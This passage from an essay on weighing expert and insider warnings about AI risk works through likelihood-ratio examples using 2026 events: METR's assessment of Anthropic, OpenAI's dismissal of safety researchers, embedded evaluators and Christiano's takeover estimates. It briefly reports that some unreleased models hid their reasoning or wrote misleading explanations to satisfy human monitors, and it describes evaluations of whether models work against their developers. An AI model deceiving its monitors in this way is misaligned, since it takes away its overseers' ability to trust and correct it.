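That would hardly affect Coxon's sincerity. Goertzel himself says that the fear "seems heartfelt", and a man who has held an opinion for five years is less likely to be faking it. What changes is how much his time inside the companies adds. Suppose that such a campaigner would resign and warn the public with probability 0.5 if the danger were serious and 0.4 if it were small. The likelihood ratio is

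0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25

even though he is entirely sincere. He would still have had some chance to be reassured by what he saw, which is why the ratio stays above 1.

Goertzel's account also makes the resignation look like a smaller sacrifice. The resignation made Coxon famous, so leaving before his shares vested would be less of a loss if he wanted to campaign about AI than if he wanted a career in the industry. The size of the loss is uncertain, because Goertzel found reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic ranging from six weeks to four months. If it was six weeks, Coxon was four and a half months from receiving his shares, not two.

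None of this applies to Coxon's reports of what his colleagues say and how models behave in tests. Other people at Anthropic can confirm or deny those reports, and Hubinger confirmed one of them.

### Reasons that outsiders cannot inspect

An insider's reasons are often secret, which leaves a listener little to check except who the speaker is. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd uses the term "black-box expertise" for expert opinions that nobody could investigate even if they wanted to. The expert may withhold the method, the evidence or the reasoning. Boyd's main example in *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* (Prindle Institute, 2023) is an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. The firm cited a "proprietary database" and more than 100 unnamed experts.

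Boyd argues that hidden reasons make experts harder to recognise, though he accepts that everybody has to trust experts without examining their evidence. Laypeople judge expertise partly by how well someone explains a view and answers criticism, and they can't do that when a speaker gives only a conclusion. They also struggle to tell an expert from an epistemic trespasser, someone who makes judgements outside their own field. When the film director James Cameron said he had warned everyone about AI in 1984, with *The Terminator*, people could discount the remark because they knew who he was. If a less famous trespasser gives a confident number, people can't tell it from an expert's.

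Another of Boyd's examples is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who spoke of a 50/50 chance of catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level. Boyd calls the basis of this opinion completely opaque. That is a little harsh, since Christiano had published essays on how AI might escape human control, but people who saw the number in a headline couldn't tell how he reached it. Hinton is unusually frank about such estimates and told CNN that anyone who makes them is making a wild guess.

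AI companies have better excuses for secrecy than a consulting firm does, because their evidence could help competitors or criminals, but listeners still can't examine that evidence. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources, who said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

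Two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry exists, but like the signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, they can't show how common it is. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. The report is most useful for its specific claims about misleading explanations, which someone with access could test. Neither company denied those claims in the replies that IBTimes UK quotes. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal didn't make it safe.

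METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is more transparent. METR spent 11 weeks on it, had access to internal data and conducted about 15 staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. It also warned that its index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

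Anthropic had the right to black out anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

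Outsiders can't reproduce METR's main result from public information. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR itself admits the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

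There are some reasons for that trust. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already thought. METR was also willing to contradict its host, Anthropic, concluding after it compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish, who had seen all the evidence, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the assessment is about speed, so even a reader who trusts it completely learns little from it about whether anyone will be able to control the result.

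### The dismissals at OpenAI

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge what happens to insiders who talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* gives both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

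Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. To decide between them, an outsider would need to see what the researchers passed on and what the rules allowed, which the company treats as sensitive. The researchers' dismissal is not evidence either way about the danger of AI. It is also weaker evidence of their sincerity than a resignation would be, because they may not have expected to lose their jobs.

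The dismissals could still affect what the public hears. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who see colleagues fired after a dispute over contact with an evaluator may tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI was right to fire them.

### Who stays silent

Most employees of AI companies say nothing in public about extinction. When Palisade Research, a non-profit, released interviews with insiders about the risk, most of the interviewees were former employees. Mowshowitz says that current employees face cultural pressure not to discuss the subject and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies would hardly discourage such talk if they were using fear as marketing. This is a fair objection to the cruder versions of the marketing theory, though a company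 might want only its executives to voice the fear, in words it had approved.

The employees most willing to speak are also likely to leave. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought she would be more effective and more comfortable arguing for safety from outside. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she says she was one of the company's most openly critical employees. If people like her keep leaving, the company's staff will sound calmer over time even though no one has become less worried.

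All this suggests that the public hears too little worry from insiders, but it also hears too little from insiders who aren't worried. Researchers who think everything is fine have no reason to resign in protest, and newspapers wouldn't report their lack of worry. The number of resignations is therefore weak evidence of how many insiders are afraid. At a company with 1,000 researchers, six public resignations could mean that 600 think the danger is serious and 1% of them resigned, or that only 100 think so and 6% of them resigned.

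Several warnings close together are also hard to interpret. Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Mowshowitz sees such departures as part of a "preference cascade", in which people who had hidden an opinion voice it once others have done so. Unlike people in an information cascade, who adopt an opinion because others seem to hold it, these people already held theirs and may have had their own reasons for it. The two cascades look alike from outside, so it helps to find out whether a speaker had expressed the worry privately before it became common to say so.

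An anonymous survey of all the researchers at a company would avoid much of this trouble if nearly everyone answered. It could also test Marks's claim that senior staff are more concerned than junior staff.

### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Since October 2026 both companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The terms vary by arrangement.

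| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Limits on what they publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed, August to October | Internal test scores, training data and staff interviews, with a few items withheld | Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and METR could say whether its findings depended on it |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
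| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The embedded team at Anthropic has six people, office space and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say.

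Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges is right that METR lacks a supervisor's authority. A bank can't choose or remove its supervisor, and the supervisor's employer can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

Published findings may settle some insiders' claims. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether any model has tried to do so inside the company, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Axios's sources had similar worries. If Apollo confirms that models write misleading explanations for their monitors, listeners will no longer have to rely on unnamed employees. If it searches thoroughly and finds nothing, the employees' warning will deserve less weight. In either case, the findings will cover only present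 models.

OpenAI's terms are strictest about what employees tell the evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstandings. But if a researcher confides a worry to Apollo that rests on judgement rather than a document, the public will hear about it only if OpenAI agrees. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to attest to something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. Many refusals would be a reason for suspicion, but readers still wouldn't know what the employees had said.

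## Weighing a researcher against a non-profit's director: a worked comparison

Each of these checks helps a listener set the likelihood ratio of a speaker's statement. Relevant knowledge, good past predictions and inside evidence move the ratio further from 1. A stake moves it closer to 1 if the statement serves the speaker's interest, and further from 1 if the statement goes against that interest. Independence matters only once a second person has spoken, so the listener can consider it after setting a ratio for each speaker.

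### Three pairings

Take a listener who starts with a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1:9. The researcher has no stake. Like the candid scientist in the earlier examples, he has a ratio of 3 when he warns and one-third when he reassures. The director runs a safety non-profit whose donors fear AI, so she has the campaigner's ratios, 1.19 for a warning and 0.25 for a reassurance. (All these figures are invented, including the 10%.) A listener who hears only one statement ends up here:

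| Statement | Likelihood ratio | Chance of serious danger afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher warns | 3 | 25% |
| Researcher reassures | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| Director warns | 1.19 | 11.7% |
| Director reassures | 0.25 | 2.7% |

If the two speak independently, the listener multiplies their ratios. When the researcher warns and the director reassures, the combined ratio is

3 × 0.25 = 0.75

and the chance of serious danger falls from 10% to 7.7%. The listener ends up less worried than before, even though the speaker with no stake has warned, because the director so rarely reassures anyone. When both warn, the ratio is 3 × 1.19 ≈ 3.56 and the chance rises to 28.4%, only 3.4 points more than after the researcher's warning alone. When the researcher reassures and the director warns, the chance falls to 4.2%, and her warning has hardly made a difference.

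So the director's warning is worth much less than the researcher's, but her reassurance is worth slightly more than his.

Her reassurance is also the hardest statement to put a number on. A statement that a speaker almost never makes can be very strong evidence, but a small error in estimating how rare it is can reverse the conclusion. The ratio of 0.25 assumes that she would reassure the public with probability 0.05 if the danger were serious. If the true figure is 0.10, perhaps because she hopes for a job at an AI company, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5, and in the first pairing the listener's estimate rises to 14.3% instead of falling to 7.7%. The same correction lowers her probability of warning under serious danger from 0.95 to 0.90, but when both warn, this only lowers the result from 28.4% to 27.3%.

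### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. A director with deep technical knowledge still warns with probability 0.95 if the danger is serious, but only 0.50 if it is small, so her likelihood ratios are 1.9 for a warning and 0.1 for a reassurance. A researcher with shares in an AI company and a director whose donors are in the AI industry both have the same ratios as the company executive, 4 for a warning and 0.84 for a reassurance.

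| Assumption changed | Researcher warns, director reassures | Both warn | Researcher reassures, director warns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.7% | 28.4% | 4.2% |
| Listener starts at 1% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Listener starts at 50% | 42.9% | 78.1% | 28.4% |
| Director has deep technical knowledge | 3.2% | 38.8% | 6.6% |
| Researcher holds shares in an AI company | 10% | 34.5% | 10% |
| Director's donors are in the AI industry | 21.9% | 57.1% | 12.9% |

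The starting probability affects the result most, and a listener cannot get it by checking the speakers. Two listeners who assess the researcher and the director identically can hear the same two warnings and, from different starting probabilities, end at 3.5% and 78.1%. People who argue about whom to trust may instead disagree about how likely the danger seemed before anyone spoke. That was at least part of the disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, where the sceptics said that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed stronger evidence.

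The next factor is who funds the director. When she contradicts the researcher's warning, the listener's estimate should end at 7.7% if her donors fear AI and at 21.9% if they sell it. Looking up the donors takes a few minutes and is probably the best use of that time.

Even if the director has technical knowledge, her warning has a lower ratio than the researcher's, because she would give it half the time if the danger were small. To match his ratio of 3, she would have to warn in fewer than a third of the cases where the danger is small, and her donors might not tolerate that much restraint.

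The two results of 10% in the row about shares are correct. When a researcher with shares reassures the public and a director with worried donors warns it, each is saying what serves their interests. Their ratios cancel (0.84 × 1.19 = 1), so the listener's estimate stays at 10%. The ratios also cancel when both speak against their interests (4 × 0.25 = 1). They cancel exactly only because the invented figures mirror each other, but a televised argument between a company's scientist and a campaign group's head may often come close to the first case.

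Independence matters little in this example. If the director is repeating what the researcher told her, the two warnings together give 25% instead of 28.4%, because her warning carries little weight on its own. Independence matters much more when both speakers would carry weight alone. Two candid researchers with ratios of 3 would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50% if they had reached their views separately, but only to 25% if the second was repeating the first. A real pair of warnings in November 2026 raised this problem.

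### Hinton and Christiano

Paul Christiano, whose 50/50 estimate Boyd found opaque, is both a safety researcher and the director of a non-profit. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He is the founder and executive director of the Alignment Research Center, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and holds a significant stake in it.

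On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The transcript in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, includes his definition. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and a person trying to stop them would have no more success than one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition also includes a takeover that everyone survives.

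Christiano has given several figures, with different conditions. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gives the September figures. The 16 November figures come from a podcast, which Constantin (2026) reported on in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

| Date | Event | Condition | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | None (all things considered) | 4% |
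| 9 September | The same within three years | None (all things considered) | 15% |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
| 9 November | AI takeover | Realistic policy responses | "Exceptionally high", with no number |
| 16 November | AI takeover within one year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | The same | Developers race ahead without precautions | Significantly more than 10% |

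A headline could report that Christiano's estimate went from 15% to 50% in two months, but it would be wrong. The 15% allows for whatever governments and companies might do, while the coin flip assumes that they do nothing to slow down. He could hold both views at once. If he gave a 20% chance that developers take the fastest course, and put the risk at 6% otherwise, his overall figure would be

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 6% ≈ 15%

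The 20% and 6% are invented. The one-year figures are closer to a fair comparison. They rose from 4% to roughly 10%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and is a big change for ten weeks. He also told his audience that any number is a subjective opinion, because there is no model to calculate one from and no set of similar events to compare.

Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumed a deliberate sprint, a condition that is easy to overlook. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the transcript, puts the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", which could describe the present course.

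#### Running the checks on Christiano

His technical work qualifies him to judge whether methods of controlling AI will work. He is less of an expert on whether machines could overthrow a government, which the second lecture was partly about.

On the podcast he assessed his own past predictions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as generally very happy with what he wrote, except that AI has moved "way faster than I anticipated". A forecaster's assessment of his own record is weak evidence, but this admission is specific and matches what happened to most forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

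A warning deserves more weight from someone who used to be calmer than from a lifelong pessimist, but accounts differ on how calm Christiano was. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one commenter remembered him as the leading voice for the view that alignment was relatively easy, and another denied that he had taken the optimist's role in public. By 2023 he had already given the 50/50 estimate that Boyd criticised. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, the future Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. His change of mind is therefore mostly evidence about how soon the danger could come, and much less about whether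 anyone can control AI.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) partly explains the change. In two months, Christiano had gone from a 50% to a roughly two-thirds probability that AI progress would keep accelerating. He based this on data he had little confidence in. He was impressed by AI's mathematical results in October and by METR's assessment of Anthropic.

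Christiano has conflicting interests. Infobae also relays Gizmodo's point that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, but that it would be cynical to treat this as the whole explanation. Christiano told reporters in October that his own non-profit's chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. A fundraiser would have little reason to volunteer that estimate. His seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board gives him a reason to speak gently about the company, and some LessWrong commenters thought it had softened his writing. A reply in the same discussion, evidently his own, says he holds no OpenAI shares. On the podcast, speaking as a private citizen, he called for AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms for now, which would be costly for OpenAI. A listener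 who can't tell which of these interests is strongest might reasonably treat him as a candid researcher and give his warning a ratio of about 3.

#### Why their agreement is not two votes

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the first lecture. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that two days later he said he had been telling people AI might become smarter than us within ten years, "but I go to Paul's lectures", where he heard it might happen in the next 18 months. He called that terrifying and said he would tell a group of government leaders about it on Friday. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports the same remarks.

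Hinton said that Christiano's lectures changed what he planned to tell governments. He did not say that he had checked the 18-month figure or adopted it as his own forecast. A post on X saying that Christiano had "convinced him" went further than Hinton did. The figure also differs slightly from the one in Christiano's second lecture, where BetaKit quotes him as saying that there is "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". He was describing when the risk begins to matter, not predicting that anything will happen by then.

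On Friday 13 November Hinton addressed the leaders of the European Union in Dublin. McCurry, in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, reports what two of them said afterwards. Micheál Martin, the Irish premier, said Hinton had made clear that he was a scientist and not a policy expert, but had argued strongly for global regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said he had described "enormous risks", especially from runaway AI. In McCurry's account, neither mentioned 18 months.

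On the timing, there is only one opinion to count, Christiano's, because Hinton was repeating his figure of 18 months. If Hinton would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, his repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. David Coady's argument would give the repetition a little weight, since Hinton is better placed than most people to judge whether Christiano is worth listening to. People who followed the news that week could easily have thought that two eminent scientists had reached the same conclusion. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, reported their shorter timelines together and called that "the news".

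Hinton has his own view on the broader claim that AI could escape human control. He had been warning about it since 2023, and in December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%, as La Nouvelle Tribune notes. Even on this claim, the two men are not fully independent. Hinton has said that his public estimate takes account of other people's opinions, which may include Christiano's. Hinton also co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which runs the lectures, and an AI safety foundation would probably have invited a worried speaker whether the danger was large or small.

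Suppose that once Christiano has warned the public, Hinton would also do so with probability 0.9 if the danger were serious and 0.6 if it were small. His warning then adds a ratio of 1.5, and together they give

3 × 1.5 = 4.5

A listener who began at 10% should move to about 33%. The figure would have been 50% if the listener had counted the two warnings as independent, and 25% if Hinton had only been repeating Christiano.

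Christiano relied partly on METR's assessment, and Hinton relied on Christiano. Anyone who treats METR's finding, Christiano's forecast and Hinton's alarm as independent evidence is therefore counting some of the same Anthropic data three times.

### Whether to defer at all

These calculations assume that a layperson should move towards what experts say. Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated this assumption at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018. Lewis, a former doctor, argued for deferring almost always. If you put your rubbish out and none of your neighbours has, you probably have the wrong day, and if a textbook surprises you, you have probably misunderstood it. On nearly every disputed question, Lewis would decide which kinds of expert are relevant, weigh them, work out what an idealised consensus among them would be, and believe that. He would give his own impression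 of the arguments no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed.

Habryka accepted much of this in principle but thought people who tried it would go wrong in practice, starting with their choice of experts. Lewis himself gave an example. Theologians believe in God and philosophers mostly don't, but philosophers of religion, who have studied the question longest, mostly do, at least in the United States. Perhaps the arguments persuaded them, or perhaps believers are more likely to take up the subject. Lewis admitted that people can adjust the list of experts until they get the answer they wanted. Anyone can do this with AI too, by choosing whether to consult superforecasters (0.38%), AI researchers (10%) or leaders in existential safety (25%).

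Lewis replied that people should be judged by accuracy, not status. If superforecasters have a better record than intelligence analysts, the modest thing is to follow the superforecasters. But the two men disagreed about how far such a record carries over to a new subject. Habryka thought general reasoning skill helps a lot in a new subject, and was unsure whether to trust a good physicist or a superforecaster about cold fusion. Lewis suspected most subjects require a lot of detailed knowledge, and pointed out that very good chess players aren't necessarily good at Go. The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament favours Lewis's view.

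Habryka's other objections are about what happens when everyone defers. The person who knows most about a subject will make bad decisions by deferring to people who know less, and people who all watch each other can rush into the same mistake. Deference does the most harm among the people everyone else defers to, so experts have good reason to report their own views before adjusting them, as Hinton did to METR. A listener with no opinion has much less reason to form one from scratch on these grounds.

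The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a novice who has no idea whom to trust can't use Goldman's five kinds of evidence to find out, because applying them well takes expertise the novice lacks. He accepts that they are the right kinds of evidence and that people do use them. His clearest example is independence. Scientists constantly and rightly rely on each other. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and researchers drop a line of work because others have found it hopeless. An outsider who sees them agree can't tell healthy reliance from herd behaviour without knowing what is normal in that field. People who deny climate change exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink.

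Levy thinks a layperson's judgements of this kind are about as unreliable as those of an expert who trespasses on another field. In his view, the criteria only help people extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so people who start with good sources will use the criteria well, but those who start with bad sources will go further wrong. He wants philosophers to stop trying to solve the problem and to promote better trust instead.

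His argument counts against treating the ratios in this comparison as measurements. A listener cannot know that Hinton's warning adds a ratio of 1.5 rather than 1.2 or 2.5, and an expert could probably do only slightly better. But the argument doesn't rule out cruder judgements. A listener can know that Hinton got the 18 months from Christiano without understanding machine learning, because Hinton said so. Most people can also find out who funds a non-profit. These facts are enough to rule out some mistakes, even if they aren't enough to produce a trustworthy number.

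Levy's alternative also has the same problem as Grundmann's advice to follow the consensus. There is no consensus on extinction from AI, so even a listener who places trust well will find trustworthy people on both sides.

### When the choice need not be settled

Two people who can't agree on whom to believe may still agree on what to do. The expected benefit of a safety measure is the probability of disaster, times the share of that risk the measure removes, times the loss it would prevent. The measure is worth its cost if

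probability > cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose that a measure costs 1 unit, that the disaster would be 1,000 times as bad, and that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. The threshold is

1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 1%

The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project gave a median of 0.12% and the concerned group 20%. Only the second figure is above the threshold, so the two groups should disagree about this measure. If the measure cost only 0.01 units, the threshold would be 0.01%. Both medians are above that, so the groups could adopt the measure together without resolving their disagreement about AI.

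With the same loss and the same share removed, they would both accept any measure that cost less than 0.12 units and both reject any that cost more than 20. Between those costs, the right choice depends on which of them is right about the risk. Many of the most debated policies, such as a long pause in AI development, probably fall within this wide range.

For the measure that costs 1 unit, a listener who began at 10% doesn't need to decide how much weight to give the researcher and the director, because the three pairings gave 7.7%, 28.4% and 4.2%, all above 1%. A listener who began at 1% does need to decide, because the results were 0.8%, 3.5% and 0.4%, and only the second is above 1%.

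It also helps to judge the parts of a proposal separately. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. A sceptic has little reason to support the stop, which would be very expensive, but the better security would cost much less. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company has good reasons to keep such people out even if the risk of a takeover is zero.

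The weakest part of the formula is the loss. It is hard to say whether human extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of some regulation, or a million times. The answer depends on whether one counts only the people alive now or also everyone who might have lived later, which philosophers have debated for decades. If the loss is 1,000 times larger, the threshold is 1,000 times lower, and the measure that costs 1 unit becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.001%. With a large enough loss, almost any measure passes at almost any probability, including incompatible ones such as a ban on advanced AI and a crash programme to build a safe version first.

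Some people avoid the calculation by setting a limit on how much risk they will accept. Yoshua Bengio, whom Wiblin quotes, says that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. A government can use a limit like this to decide when to be alarmed, but not to choose between measures, because the limit leaves out what they cost and whether they work.

The share of risk a measure would remove can be as uncertain as the probability of disaster. If a measure removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that strict limits on AI would increase existential risk, the share is negative, and a higher probability of disaster strengthens the case against such limits. Two people who both put the risk at 20% can therefore disagree about policy, and learning which expert to trust about AI would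 not resolve their disagreement.

### Common errors

| Error | Sign |
| --- | --- |
| Taking prestige for relevant knowledge | The listener mentions the speaker's prize in support of a claim about politics or economics |
| Taking funding for refutation | The critic can name a donor but not a mistake |
| Counting an echo as a second opinion | Both warnings go back to the same lecture, survey or assessment |
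| Dropping the condition | A percentage has lost its "if" or its deadline |
| Using one standard for warnings and another for reassurances | The listener has looked up the donors on one side only |

Prestige misleads most when the speaker is an expert on a closely related subject. Hinton reportedly told the leaders in Dublin that he was not a policy expert. He does support global regulation, but a leader who later cites that as a Nobel laureate's support is ignoring his caveat.

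The error about funding is harder to catch because the donor is often real and relevant. But the ratio for the director's warning was still above 1 after the discount for her donors.

A listener can check for a double standard by imagining that someone with the same career and income had said the opposite, and asking whether the same objection would come to mind. Freedom Bunker reports that Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that a 10% estimate from Hinton was "not grounded on science". That complaint is fair, since Hinton himself has called such estimates wild guesses, but it applies equally to anyone who says the risk is practically zero.

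A double standard distorts a listener's estimate more with each statement they hear. Suppose that ten candid and independent researchers speak. Five warn, each with a ratio of 3, and five reassure, each with a ratio of one-third. The ten statements cancel, so a listener who began at 10% should stay there. A listener who accepts the warnings but dismisses every reassurance as complacency multiplies the odds by 3 five times and ends at 96%. Another who accepts the reassurances but dismisses every warning as hype ends at 0.05%.
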